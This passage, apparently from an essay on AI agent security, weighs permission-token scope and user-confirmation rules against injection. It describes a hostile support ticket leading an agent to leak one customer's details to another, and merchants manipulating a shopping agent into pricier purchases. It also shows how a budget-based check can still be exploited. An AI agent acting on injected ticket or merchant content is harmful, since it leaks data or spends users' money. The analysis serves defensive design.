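Even a well-informed issuer has to choose how much a token permits. A token that allows email to any customer would let support staff work without interruption, but a hostile ticket could then make the agent send one customer's details to another. Requiring a separate token for every message would prevent that if users read each request carefully. However, testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that users wouldn't.

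Louck and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off. Their rule asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. It flagged all 68 manipulated carts, as expected, since every promoted product cost more. On 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it interrupted all 16 users who had stated no budget and none of the 8 who had.

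They conclude that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems too generous, because the rule treats any purchase within the budget as authorised. If a user sets a limit of $400 when a suitable product costs $350, a merchant's false claim can still cost that user $50 without prompting any questions.
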